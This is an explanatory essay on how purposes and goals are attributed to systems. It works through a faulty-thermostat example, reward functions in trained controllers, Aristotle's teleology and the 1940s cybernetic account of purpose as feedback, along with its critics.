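# Attributing goals to systems by what they do

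## What "the purpose of a system" can mean

People attribute purposes to many things besides people, as when they say that a heart is for pumping blood, that a tax office exists to collect revenue or that a chess program plays to win. Philosophers call the study of such purposes teleology, from the Greek *telos*, meaning "end". Those in the field have long disagreed about what determines a thing's purpose. Some hold that a made thing has whatever purpose its makers or users had in mind. Others hold that an observer finds the purpose by watching what the thing does, a view the British management theorist Stafford Beer expressed as "the purpose of a system is what it does". The dispute matters more in practice now that developers train many machines instead of writing out their behaviour by hand, because a developer's wishes are a poor guide to what a trained machine will do.

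Attributing a purpose to a system is difficult partly because "purpose" can mean several different things. For example, the owner of a household thermostat sets it to 20°C, but a faulty sensor reads 5 degrees too low. The thermostat therefore switches the heater off only when the room reaches 25°C, and in ordinary weather the room stays at about that temperature. During one very cold week, the heater runs continuously but is too weak to warm the room above 15°C. The heater burns gas in both periods.

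The room with the faulty sensor has two separate problems. Its temperature measurement is inaccurate all year, and its heating is too weak in the cold week. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses a similar example, an office that someone wants to keep within 2 degrees of 20°C. This requires a thermostat that measures the temperature accurately and enough heating or cooling capacity to counteract the surroundings.

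So what is the thermostat's purpose? At least four answers are defensible.

| What "purpose" might refer to | Answer in this case | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner wants | 20°C | The dial, or the owner's word |
| What the device maintains | 25°C | How the heater responds as the room warms and cools |
| What results | 15°C in the cold week; burnt gas throughout | A thermometer and the gas meter |
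| What people keep such devices for | A room at whatever temperature the user chooses | Why people make, buy and replace thermostats |

If a thermostat's owner complains that it isn't doing its job and an engineer reports that it reliably holds 25°C, both can be right, because they mean different things by the thermostat's purpose.

### Terms for the different answers

A *system* is a set of interacting parts that an observer marks off from its surroundings. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that an observer can draw the boundary around a thermostat in several ways, and that the choice can change whether the system counts as an agent. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, imagine that someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat still switches the heater on whenever the room is cold, which makes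 the room colder. Designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is taken together with its designers, because only that larger system adapts to the altered heater.

*Behaviour* is everything a system does that an observer can see from outside, including how it responds when conditions change. The responses matter because someone who watched only during the cold week would see a heater running constantly in a room at 15°C and could not tell whether the thermostat would have switched it off at 20°C, at 25°C or never.

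The *designer* decides how a system will work, and the *operator* puts it to use. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act makes roughly the same distinction. It defines a "provider" as one who develops a system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name, and a "deployer" as one who uses a system under their own authority. *Intent* is what a designer or operator wants the system to achieve, and the two can differ. A thermostat's manufacturer wants a device that will hold any temperature on the dial, while its owner wants 20°C.

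A *goal*, by contrast, is the outcome the system itself is directed at, even if the system never reaches it and nobody intended it. On the plainest reading of its behaviour, this thermostat has the goal of 25°C, though one could also describe it as aiming at 20°C with a mistaken belief about the temperature. Having a goal in this sense does not make something an agent in any rich sense. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that a thermostat does not meet even the minimum for being an agent, because it "carries a setpoint and little else" and only compares the current temperature with that setpoint.

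An *effect* is anything that a system's activity brings about, and a *side effect* is a regular effect that the system is not directed at. A side effect can be expected, like the burnt gas that the owner knows about and pays for every month. It is not quite the same as an unintended result, which is defined by what a person meant to do rather than by the system's own goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the shavings from woodcarving as an example of an unintended by-product, because the carver meant to make something else. The two terms need to be separate because a result can be unintended without being a side effect. The owner never intended the extra 5 degrees in the living room, but the thermostat steers the room to exactly that temperature.

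*Failure* also needs a standard, since it means falling short of some outcome. In ordinary weather the thermostat reaches its own goal but misses the owner's intent by 5 degrees. In the cold week it falls 5 degrees short of the owner's intent and 10 degrees short of its own goal.

That leaves *function*, which is what a part or system is for, even when it malfunctions. Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) gives the example of a thermostat's bimetallic strip, whose function is to gauge temperature. If the strip causes the 5-degree error, it still has that function but performs it badly. The function of the whole device is more general than the owner's intent, so the function stays the same when that intent changes and the owner turns the dial down to 18°C.

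Philosophers disagree about where even tools and appliances get their functions. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* holds that an artefact must have an intended function and can therefore always malfunction. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, calls the idea that an artefact's function depends on its maker's intentions "fatally flawed". Neither view settles what the faulty thermostat is directed at, because no maker intended 25°C.

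### Purposes from outside and purposes a thing has in itself

A fork is for holding food only because people make and use forks that way. Philosophers call this kind of purpose *extrinsic*. An *intrinsic* purpose is one that a thing has in itself, regardless of anyone's use or opinion. For example, Aristotle thought an acorn has the telos of becoming an oak.

The thermostat is hard to classify. Its owner gives it an extrinsic purpose, keeping the room at 20°C, just as a diner gives one to a fork. But unlike a fork, which does nothing when the food slips off, a thermostat responds when the room cools. Many twentieth-century philosophers of science took this difference as the mark of a machine with a goal of its own. As Tugby (2024) explains in *The property of goal-directedness*, they held that a designer's intentions often explain historically why a machine has its organisation, but are neither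 necessary nor sufficient for its goal. A device that came together by accident with the same organisation would act in the same way, and a designed device can pursue something other than what its designer wanted. In 1950, Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener gave the example of a weapon whose organisation directs it at innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions.

The argument that intentions are insufficient seems the stronger of the two, because it requires only a faulty sensor, while the other requires a lucky accident. It supports only the claim that a machine's goal can differ from its designer's intent. Intent can still be evidence of the goal, since most thermostats hold the temperature set on the dial. Someone who knows nothing else about a thermostat should expect it to hold that temperature.

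Often an observer can't read a system's goal directly. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes a theorist studying a robot that someone else designed for a purpose the theorist may not know. The theorist asks whether the robot's actions are consistent with trying to achieve some goal, and must allow for more than one such goal.

### Optimised systems

An engineer wrote the thermostat's rule, but other systems get their rules from a search. An *optimised system* is one shaped by a process that compares alternatives and keeps those that score better on some measure.

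A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. The thermostat's policy is to run the heater when the reading is below 20 and stop it otherwise. A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each state or action. People use reward functions to train systems and to describe their goals. *Training* is the repeated adjustment of a system's internal settings so that it scores better. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error with a reward function. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of a robot arm that learns to grasp objects by refining its strategy from feedback, without being given the correct movements.

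Suppose now that a developer wants a room at 20°C and trains a heating controller to replace the thermostat. The developer rewards the controller for keeping the sensor's reading close to 20, but uses the same faulty sensor. If the room's true temperature is *T*, the sensor reads *T* − 5, and the reward is

−|(*T* − 5) − 20| = −|*T* − 25|.

The reward is highest when the room is at 25°C, so training favours controllers that keep it there, even though the developer wanted 20°C and the number 25 appears nowhere in the instructions. The "purpose" of a trained system might therefore refer to its reward function, as well as to the developer's intent or the goal, if any, of the controller that training produces. A reward function that favours 25°C does not guarantee a controller with that goal in every kind of weather, because training compares controllers only in the conditions it includes.

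In non-binding guidelines on European law, the European Commission distinguishes an AI system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its "intended purpose", which is the use the provider intends for it and may differ from those objectives. Objectives can be explicit, when a developer encodes them directly, or implicit, when someone has to deduce them from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. The Commission's example is a company's virtual assistant whose objective is to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and whose intended purpose is to help a department with its work. In this example the objective and the purpose differ only mildly, because the objective serves the purpose. The guidelines give no procedure for deducing an implicit objective from behaviour, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

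### Three demands on any account

An account of how a system's behaviour shows its goal must allow for failure, separate goals from side effects, and avoid assigning a goal to every object. Philosophers of biology have similar tests for theories of function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), in its 2026 revision, lists three that have become standard: a theory should explain something, distinguish real functions from accidental usefulness, and allow for malfunction.

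A system can fail to achieve its purpose, so its purpose can't be just whatever outcome it produces. Tugby notes that a knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything. Similarly, the thermostat did not acquire the goal of 15°C when the weather turned. But an observer who allows for unreached goals can't infer the goal from the outcome alone. Tugby repeats an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out. The crouching is consistent with hunting either a mouse or a bird.

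Some philosophers reject the requirement that a theory of function account for malfunction. Robert Cummins is one of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On his approach, a weak heart with a hole in its septum lacks the function of circulating blood at the level needed to sustain life. This view is consistent, but it creates a problem when applied to goals. The thermostat would not have the goal of 25°C in the cold week and would gain it when the weather improved, although nothing inside the thermostat had changed.

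A system can produce a side effect every time it runs, so regularity can't be what makes an outcome a goal. Noses dependably hold up glasses. A heater burns gas whenever it heats, and in the cold week it burns gas more regularly than it gets the room warm. A better clue is that the heater stays off on a mild afternoon when sunshine alone brings the room to 25°C, which would be strange if its goal were to burn gas. Being perfectly suited to an outcome isn't enough to make that outcome a goal either. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a rock of just the right size to block a pipe is ideal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

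The hardest requirement for an account of goals to meet is that some things have no goal. Most people would agree with Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, that a woodpecker hunting for grubs is goal-directed and a pendulum returning to rest is not. But Abel and colleagues argue that one can describe every system with outputs as if it had a goal. In their examples, a broken thermostat whose output always sets the room to 20° has the goal "set the temperature to 20°", and a rock has the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. An observer needs a further principle to rule out such goals, and they hold that the choice of principle is arbitrary.

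That last step goes further than the examples support. They show that fit alone is too easy to achieve to count as evidence. They leave open whether some principles work better than others for a purpose such as prediction, and Abel and colleagues themselves mention usefulness as a common standard. *Agents and Devices* (2018) applies such a standard to a falling stone. Anyone who interprets the stone as wanting to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws predict the path more easily without assuming that it wants anything. For a thermostat, the two kinds of description are about equally simple, which makes it a borderline case.

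It is also hard for an account of goals to allow for failure without attributing goals to rocks. The more failure it allows, the more goals it attributes. If a system may have a goal that it never reaches or visibly approaches, then a pebble on a beach may have the goal of reaching the moon.

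## Telos in Aristotle

Aristotle developed the idea of a *telos*, or end, in the fourth century BC, mainly to explain plants and animals. A thing's telos is the outcome for the sake of which it exists or happens. Identifying it requires knowing both what things of that kind regularly become and what is good for them, so behaviour is only part of the evidence. On Aristotle's principles, a pebble could not have the moon as its end, because it consists of earth, which naturally moves downwards.

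### The four causes

In the *Physics*, Aristotle holds that people don't think they know a thing until they have grasped why it is so, and that "why" can have four kinds of answer. Translators call these answers causes, although a modern reader would probably use that word only for the efficient cause.

| Cause | Question | House | Human being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | What is it made out of? | Bricks and beams | The matter that the mother provides |
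| Formal | What is it? | The form that makes bricks and beams a house | The human form |
| Efficient | Where did the change come from? | The art of building | The father, a fully developed human being |
| Final | What is it for? | Shelter for people and their belongings | A fully developed human being |

The entries for the human being follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* and include Aristotle's mistaken view that a father supplies a child's form and a mother only its matter. For a house, Aristotle names the art of building as the efficient cause, rather than the builder, since a builder builds because he has the art. The builder may also be pale or musical, but those traits don't help explain the house.

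Bricks have no tendency of their own to become a house, and do so only because a builder has an art whose end is shelter. A plant or animal, by contrast, has what Aristotle calls a nature, an inner source of movement and rest, and its end belongs to that nature. He repeats the earlier thinker Antiphon's observation that if someone planted a wooden bed and it sprouted, wood would come up and not another bed. Human beings, however, do produce human beings. In an organism, therefore, the formal, efficient and final causes largely coincide, as in human development, which starts with one mature human being and ends with another.

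Aristotle also thinks that the end explains the material, not the other way round. A saw has to be made of iron because it has to cut. He compares people who explain nature by its materials alone to someone who thinks a wall forms because heavy stones naturally sink to the bottom and light timber rises to the top. The stones and timber are necessary only if there is to be a wall. Scholars call this *hypothetical necessity*.

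### The argument of *Physics* II.8

In the eighth chapter of the second book, Aristotle presents those opponents' argument. Rising vapour cools, turns into water and falls, and the corn grows as a result, but the rain does not fall in order to make it grow, just as it does not fall in order to spoil corn on a threshing floor when it happens to do that. The same may be true of teeth. On this view, the front teeth come up sharp and the molars broad because of their materials, and it is a coincidence that this arrangement suits tearing and grinding. Animals whose parts happened to fit together survived and the others perished, like the "man-faced ox-progeny" of the earlier philosopher Empedocles. Later theories of function based on natural selection developed this idea much further.

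Aristotle thinks it impossible that this is the true view. Scharle (2015), in *Man from man but not bed from bed*, reconstructs his reply in detail, and in outline it runs:

1. Teeth and similar parts come about either by coincidence or for an end.
2. Teeth, like everything natural, come about in the same way always or for the most part.
3. Nothing that comes about by coincidence or chance does so always or for the most part.
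4. Therefore teeth do not come about by coincidence, and must come about for an end.
5. Teeth come about by nature, as the opponent agrees.
6. Therefore some of what comes about by nature does so for an end.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But many commentators, according to Scharle, think that Aristotle simply assumes what he needs to prove.

The least controversial premise is that teeth come about by nature. Empedocles' followers thought that only earth, air, fire and water have natures, while Aristotle thought that each animal has one too. Both sides can accept the premise because it doesn't specify whether the nature belongs to the animal or to the elements in it.

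The claim that teeth arise either by coincidence or for an end seems to leave out a third possibility, that something happens by necessity and has no end. Aristotle accepts such cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he says in the *Metaphysics* that an eclipse of the moon has no final cause, and an eclipse is hardly a coincidence. Scharle therefore takes the premise to cover only things that already look purposive. The opponent admits that teeth look as if they were for biting and offers coincidence as a rival explanation, so if that explanation fails, nothing is left to challenge the appearance. This reading saves the premise, but the argument then can't be used to find ends where nobody suspected them.

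The premise that nothing coincidental is regular depends on what Aristotle means by chance. For him, a chance result has a cause and is something a person could have aimed at, but it comes about incidentally. In his example, a man who is collecting subscriptions for a feast goes somewhere for a different reason and happens to get his money there. He would have gone for the money if he had known he could get it there. If he always or normally went to that place when collecting payments, nobody would call it chance.

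On this definition, regular coincidences look impossible, but Aristotle's opponent, the follower of Empedocles, has a good answer, which Scharle sets out as a dilemma. If Aristotle means that teeth have always grown this way, the opponent denies it, because badly arranged animals were once common. If he means only that teeth grow this way nowadays, the opponent agrees but says that regular things can still be coincidental, since the present regularity began as a series of lucky accidents. The scholar John Cooper thinks Aristotle was relying on his belief that species are eternal. That makes the argument consistent, but it then depends on a premise that the opponent rejects and that later turned out to be false.

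The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a more modest reading, which draws on work by Alan Code. Animals regularly grow teeth that suit their needs. Material necessity might explain why the teeth grow, but calling the fit a coincidence leaves it unexplained. On this reading, Aristotle offers the end as the best explanation of the fit and doesn't claim to have proved that there are ends in nature.

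This is the most defensible version of the argument, and it had some force against Empedocles. Aristotle complains that on Empedocles' theory anything might come from any seed, whereas olives come from one kind and people from another. Survival of the well-arranged can't explain a regular fit unless the survivors pass their arrangement on. Once biologists had theories of both natural selection and inheritance, they could explain the fit without an end as a further cause, and Aristotle's explanation was no longer the best one.

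### The winter rain

Aristotle supports his claim about regularity by remarking that people attribute frequent rain to chance in summer but not in winter. The remark has caused a long dispute. If everything is either a coincidence or for an end, and winter rain is not a coincidence, then it must be for an end, and the obvious candidate is making the corn grow.

David Furley and David Sedley accept that rain falls for the sake of the crop. On Sedley's reading, the purposes in nature extend from lower things to higher ones and ultimately serve human beings. Scharle reports that most scholars now think Aristotle meant that winter rain makes corn grow for an end. She objects that Aristotle's opponent had offered rain and corn as an obvious case of coincidence, so merely mentioning the season would give him no reason to change his mind. She thinks Aristotle was talking about winter rain on its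 own, and that water has an end that doesn't depend on crops. *Aristóteles y la lluvia, una vez más* (2010) also rejects the view that rain falls for the sake of the crop.

Others try to separate Aristotle's argument for ends in nature from the example of rain. Dominick (2011) suggests in *Climate and Teleology in Aristotle's Physics II.8* that climate, which is regular and beneficial, may be for something even if rain isn't. Olesiak (2015) argues in *Necessity and the Physicalist Account in Aristotle's Physics* that rainfall has no nature of its own and so can't count for or against ends in nature.

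The wording supports the narrower readings, because Aristotle's reply mentions the seasons but not the corn. If his choice between coincidence and ends applies only to things that look purposive, winter rain can be an example of regularity without having an end. On a broader reading the argument proves too much, since it would imply that every eclipse has an end.

### Last stages, failures and by-products

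In *Physics* II.2, Aristotle says that the last stage of a thing's development counts as its end only if it is also "best". He calls it absurd of a poet to have said that a dead man has reached the end for which he was born. If a thing's end were just its last stage, or the result it most reliably produces, every animal's end would be death, since all animals die but not all reach maturity.

Aristotle uses "best" to mean best in relation to the thing's own essential nature. Sharp front teeth, for example, are good for an animal that has to tear its food. An observer therefore needs some idea of what living well is for an animal in order to know its end, and a record of its movements won't supply this by itself. Aristotle is less strict about human action, where he says it makes no difference whether the end is really good or only appears so.

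A thing can also fail to reach its end. A grammarian who makes a mistake in writing and a doctor who pours out the wrong dose were still attempting something. Aristotle thinks malformed animals are failures of the same sort, judged by the standard of their kind. *When Teleology Fails* (Ezrohi, 2023) cites Aristotle's view that people born with the spleen on the right side are malformed because they are so rare.

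Rarity is not always a good guide to what counts as failure, however, since most acorns never become oaks and many feed squirrels. Aristotle claims that natural things reach their end always or for the most part "if there is no impediment", and he would no doubt count the squirrel as an impediment. But someone who went by frequency alone might decide that acorns are for feeding squirrels and that germination is the failure. To rule this out, one has to look at how the acorn develops when left alone and at what is good for an oak. The qualification about impediments lets the theory account for acorns, but it makes regularity much weaker evidence of an end than it seemed in the argument about teeth.

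The thermostat with the faulty sensor shows how much a machine's telos can differ from what the machine does. As an artefact, it gets its end from the art of making thermostats, and that end is a room at the temperature the user chooses. Aristotle would presumably class the room at 25°C as a mistake, like the doctor's wrong dose, however reliably the thermostat maintains it.

By-products need different treatment from failures, because nothing has gone wrong when they appear. In *On the Parts of Animals*, Aristotle argues that bile is a useless residue, like the contents of the bowels. He says that many results follow by necessity from the properties of a body's constituents, and that one shouldn't expect to find a final cause for every one.

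Aristotle was arguing partly against Plato, who thought that bile existed to sting the desiring part of the soul, near the liver, into obedience. Ezrohi shows that Aristotle's evidence against this came from comparing animals. Most fish have their bile near the intestines, where it can't sting the liver, and horses and deer have none. Aristotle also believed that some mice, sheep and humans have bile and others don't. A part that only some healthy members of a kind have can't be there for the sake of that kind's way of life. So in his view bile was not a regular result, as teeth are, and excrement is the better example of a regular by-product. He was wrong about the facts, since all humans naturally have bile, and it helps them digest fat.

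In *On the Generation of Animals*, Aristotle says that an eye exists for a purpose but its blueness does not, unless blueness is characteristic of the whole kind. Human eyes vary in colour, so on his account their colours have no purpose. All cattle have dark eyes, so his exception allows that the darkness may have a purpose.

He also reports that all children have bluish eyes just after birth, and explains this by the weakness of the newborn eye and the small amount of liquid in it, without appealing to any purpose. His own biology therefore includes regular results that serve no purpose, so in II.8 he can't be stating a general rule that whatever happens regularly has one.

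A physical explanation of a feature also does not show that the feature is a mere by-product, since it may also exist for the sake of something. Gelber, in *Teleological Perspectives in Aristotle's Biology*, gives the example of human hair. Aristotle thought that it grows thickly on the head both by necessity, because the brain is moist, and for the sake of protection against heat and cold.

### Ends without deliberation

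In Aristotle's account, something can have an end that nobody intends. He thinks it absurd to deny that something has a purpose merely because we can't see anyone deliberating. Spiders spin webs, swallows build nests, and plants grow leaves to shade their fruit and send their roots down for nourishment, all without planning. Even "art does not deliberate", he says, and if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, ships would come about by nature. His closest comparison for nature is a doctor who treats himself, because the source of the change is in the thing that changes.

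Aristotle's comparison with art does not depend on the artisan's mind, even though builders and sculptors have plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why he names the art, not the artisan, as the efficient cause. To cast a bronze statue, someone has to make a model, prepare a mould and melt the metal. Each step is for the sake of the statue, and the sequence can be explained without mentioning any particular sculptor's beliefs or desires.

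Even an artefact's telos is distinct from its maker's intent. A builder who cares only about his fee still builds a house, whose end is shelter.

The argument from art is less convincing as evidence that ends can exist with no mind anywhere in their history. A practised builder can lay bricks without deliberating because he learned from people who wanted houses and had worked out how to build them. The comparison does establish that a lack of deliberation is not evidence that there is no end. To argue that plants have ends, Aristotle has to rely on how they develop and what benefits them.

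### How an end can be a cause

It is hard to see how an oak that doesn't yet exist could influence an acorn's growth if nobody intends the oak. According to Gelber, Aristotle did not believe that later events cause earlier ones or that a divine designer assigns purposes to things. Modern scholars disagree about what his explanation was.

Although Aristotle says that nature is a cause that operates for a purpose, Wolfgang Wieland, in a 1962 German study of the *Physics*, treated ends as concepts that people use to organise their inquiries into nature, not as forces at work in it. On this reading, there would be no need to explain how ends act in nature. Gelber reports that hardly anyone now thinks Aristotle gave teleological explanations a merely heuristic value.

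Allan Gotthelf's reading, influential since the 1970s, puts the cause in the present. An acorn has a potential for becoming an oak, and its growth is for the sake of the oak because growth is the realisation of that potential. Gotthelf adds that the potential is irreducible, meaning that the separate powers of earth, air, fire and water don't add up to it. Critics such as David Charles object that this turns the end into a feature of the efficient cause, and they try to explain what is distinctive about ends by their goodness. Charles's model is intentional action, in which an agent responds to the goodness of a goal. Gelber doubts that this helps where there is no rational agent, and points out that Aristotle closely connected efficient and final causes.

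Gotthelf's version fits Aristotle's texts about growth better. It also implies that a chemical explanation of how an acorn becomes an oak would count against Aristotle's account, because the acorn would then have no irreducible potential of the kind Gotthelf describes. Modern biology has provided much of that explanation.

Scholars also disagree about whose good an end serves. Monte Johnson, in *Aristotle on Teleology* (2005), argues that each organism's end is its own good. Sedley's human-centred reading draws support from passages in the *Politics* and *Metaphysics* that suggest one kind of thing can serve the good of another. Gelber finds Sedley's arguments compelling but notes that the biological works almost always explain a part by its use to the animal that has it. Aristotle says, for instance, that birds of prey need moist eyes to see sharply from a height, and that they need eyelids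 because moist eyes are easily injured. The dolphin is an apparent exception. Aristotle suggests that the position of its mouth gives its prey time to escape, though he adds that it also keeps the dolphin from overeating.

If an organism's end is its own good, an observer can test a proposed end by asking whether it helps the organism live. But if corn exists to feed people, its end lies outside it, and someone could study every stage of its growth without discovering that end.

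### The word "teleology" and the decline of final causes

Aristotle had no single word for the study of ends. The German philosopher Christian Wolff coined the Latin *teleologia* in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains what things are for. Wolff had God's purposes in mind, so from the start the word referred to something closer to a designer's intent than to Aristotle's telos.

By then final causes had been losing favour for a century. Francis Bacon complained that the search for them was barren, and René Descartes thought it presumptuous to guess at God's purposes. Physicists no longer needed to suppose that a falling stone was heading for the place where earth belongs. Final causes lasted longer in biology, where eyes and teeth plainly suit their functions, until Charles Darwin offered an explanation of that fit in 1859.

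Some common objections to teleology don't apply to Aristotle, since he believed neither in causes that act from the future nor in a mind behind nature. The objection that ends don't help predict a stone's path does count against him, because he thought that fire and earth move as they do by nature. Teleology returned to science in a different sense in 1943, when Rosenblueth, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow used the word for behaviour that corrects its own errors.

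## Purpose as behaviour that corrects its own errors

A thermostat, a driver keeping to a lane and a cat chasing a mouse all respond to a gap between how things are and some other state, in ways that tend to close the gap. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed that purpose, or at least the kind that science can study, is behaviour of this kind. Their proposal does not depend on a designer's intent or on Aristotle's idea of what is good for a thing.

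*Negative feedback* is control in which the gap between the present state and a target state drives action that reduces the gap. Engineers used it long before anyone had a theory of it. *The Engineering of Purpose* traces it to Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC, who built a water clock. Water runs out of a full vessel faster than out of a nearly empty one, so Ktesibios had to keep the water level constant. His mechanism resembled a modern toilet tank, in which a float opens a valve as the water falls and closes it as the water rises. James Watt's governor of 1788 regulated the speed of a steam engine on the same principle.

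The new step in the 1940s was to apply the idea to everything that seems to act for a purpose. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this step grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt during the Second World War to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but the work led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of negative feedback. Rosenblueth, a physiologist, helped to extend the idea to animals and people.

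### A classification of behaviour

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) define behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. They examine a thing's output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and how that output depends on its input (the outside events that modify the thing). They deliberately ignore its internal structure, which lets them treat machines and organisms in the same way. Almost everything behaves in this sense, so they narrow the field with a series of questions, each asked only about behaviour that got a "yes" to the one before.

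| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object itself the source of the energy in its output? | Active | Passive, like a thrown object or a soaring bird |
| May an observer interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful | Purposeless, or random |
| Do signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is under way? | Feedback, or "teleological" | Non-feedback, like a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast to correct |
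| Does the behaviour anticipate where the goal will be? | Predictive, like a cat running to where a mouse is about to be | Non-predictive, like an amoeba following whatever it reacts to |

In this scheme, a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. The scheme also divides predictive behaviour into orders. A cat chasing a mouse has to foresee only the mouse's path, but someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to foresee both the target's path and the stone's.

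By the question about energy, a gull that soars home on rising air is passive. The scheme divides only active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless, so, oddly, the gull's flight can't be purposeful. It would be better to ask whether the gull steers.

The treatment of feedback is more successful, and it allows a system to have a purpose and fail to achieve it. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light but overshoots badly. The overshoot triggers a stronger correction in the opposite direction, so the swings grow and the machine misses the light. They compare this to a patient with a damaged cerebellum who tries to bring a glass of water to his mouth. His hand swings more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. They say that his purpose "will not be fulfilled", which implies that he still has one. But the observers know his purpose because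 they asked him to lift the glass. Someone who saw only the last few swings might have trouble working it out.

### The roulette wheel, the clock, the gun and the torpedo

Rosenblueth and colleagues argue that some machines are purposeful and others are not. They call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful", and contrast it with three other devices. Manufacturers design a roulette wheel so that its results have no purpose. A clock's designer has a purpose, and the clock runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed towards any final condition. A person may use a gun to hit a target but can also fire it at random, so reaching a target is not intrinsic to what the gun does.

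On the 1943 view, a made thing does not get its purpose from its maker, so the clockmaker's intention for the clock to tell the time has no bearing on whether the clock is purposeful. An ordinary clock that is ten minutes slow stays ten minutes slow, because nothing in it responds to the error. A clock that compares itself with a radio time signal and resets its hands would be purposeful. Ktesibios's clock falls between the two, since it corrected its water level but not the time it showed. If dirt had narrowed the outlet, the float would have kept the water at the right level while the clock ran slow.

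The paper is unclear about whether purpose depends on an observer. It calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, which suggests that it does. But it also calls the torpedo *intrinsically* purposeful, which suggests that purpose is a fact about the torpedo. Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that their definition is vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but keep the concept because they find it useful. They also argue that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact and not a matter of interpretation. When we decide to drink from a glass, we select the purpose, and the muscles follow automatically. That may be true of people, but it doesn't show which facts about a torpedo would give it a purpose.

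Their distinction between feedback and non-feedback behaviour suggests a solution. They mention a machine that is set to run into a lamp although it is insensitive to light. On a single run, an observer could not tell it apart from a machine that steers by the light, since both hit the lamp. If the observer moves the lamp halfway through, only the light-sensitive machine turns. An observer can therefore detect the difference from outside without choosing an interpretation, but only by interfering with the run.

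### Richard Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the definitions as vague and as admitting trivial cases. He pointed out that under them even a motionless object "behaves" if the things around it move. He also noted that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation", a word that ordinarily covers any mutual relationship between two things.

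Almost every process ends with an object in some relationship to something else. A clock that happens to run down at midnight on New Year's Eve has reached a definite correlation in time with an event, using energy stored in its own spring. The definition was supposed to work without referring to human purposes, so we can't rule this out as the clock's goal on the grounds that nobody wanted it to stop then.

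Taylor also objected that people pursue things that don't exist. An explorer may spend years looking for a legendary city, but can't reach a correlation with a city that isn't there or receive signals from it to guide the search. A cat waiting at an empty mousehole raises the same problem.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a passage in which they imagine a car following a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They ask what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a human driver. If the man dodges to the left, the car turns left in both cases.

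This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only a living thing can behave this way. It is a weaker defence of the definitions, because it assumes the car's purpose is already clear. A driver who wanted to return the man's wallet would steer the same way until the last few metres, and then brake. An observer needs to see or predict how the chase ends to tell the two purposes apart.

In a rejoinder, Taylor admitted he should have given his own account of purpose, and offered one. He thought behaviour is purposeful when it comes from an agent's desire for something together with a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about. The belief can be tacit. A man whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor also observed that the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had discussed almost the same thesis in 1917, with the thermostat and the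 steam-engine governor among his examples.

Taylor's account easily covers the explorer, who desires to find the city and believes that it exists. But under this account, nobody can call a torpedo purposeful without first deciding whether torpedoes have beliefs and desires, which seems harder than the original question.

The objection about missing goals refutes the 1943 wording, but the wording is easy to repair. In the cold week, no room at 25°C exists to send signals to the thermostat with the faulty sensor. The thermostat operates without such signals because it compares its sensor's reading with an internal setting. Negative feedback requires a standard for comparison, but the state that the standard specifies need never exist.

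### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas objected in 1953 that the new theory confused serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo serves the purpose of the navy that fires it, but has none of its own, because nothing is at stake for it. An animal hunts because it will die if it doesn't eat. A machine still exists when someone switches it off, but an animal must keep its processes going to exist. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, defends a related view, that a goal must originate in an agent whose goal it is. Nahas also thinks the 1943 paper's unclarity about intrinsic and extrinsic purpose came from earlier behaviourist psychology.

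Jonas was right that nothing in a feedback loop shows that the system cares about the result. But his distinction between serving a purpose and having one doesn't cover a misdirected weapon like the one in Rosenblueth and Wiener's example. If a torpedo turns round and homes in on the submarine that launched it, it isn't serving the navy's purpose, and Jonas would deny that it has one of its own. The submarine's crew would still be right to say that it is directed at them, and to expect it to follow if they turn. Jonas's objection doesn't rule out goals in this thin sense, but having such a goal is no evidence that the torpedo has needs, interests or a point of view.

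### Persistence and the ball in a bowl

Even the thin sense needs a better definition than "a definite correlation". *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (Simon, 1976) lists Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel among those who tried to analyse goal-direction without mentioning goals. They shared an interest in how a system behaves over a range of conditions, rather than on one occasion.

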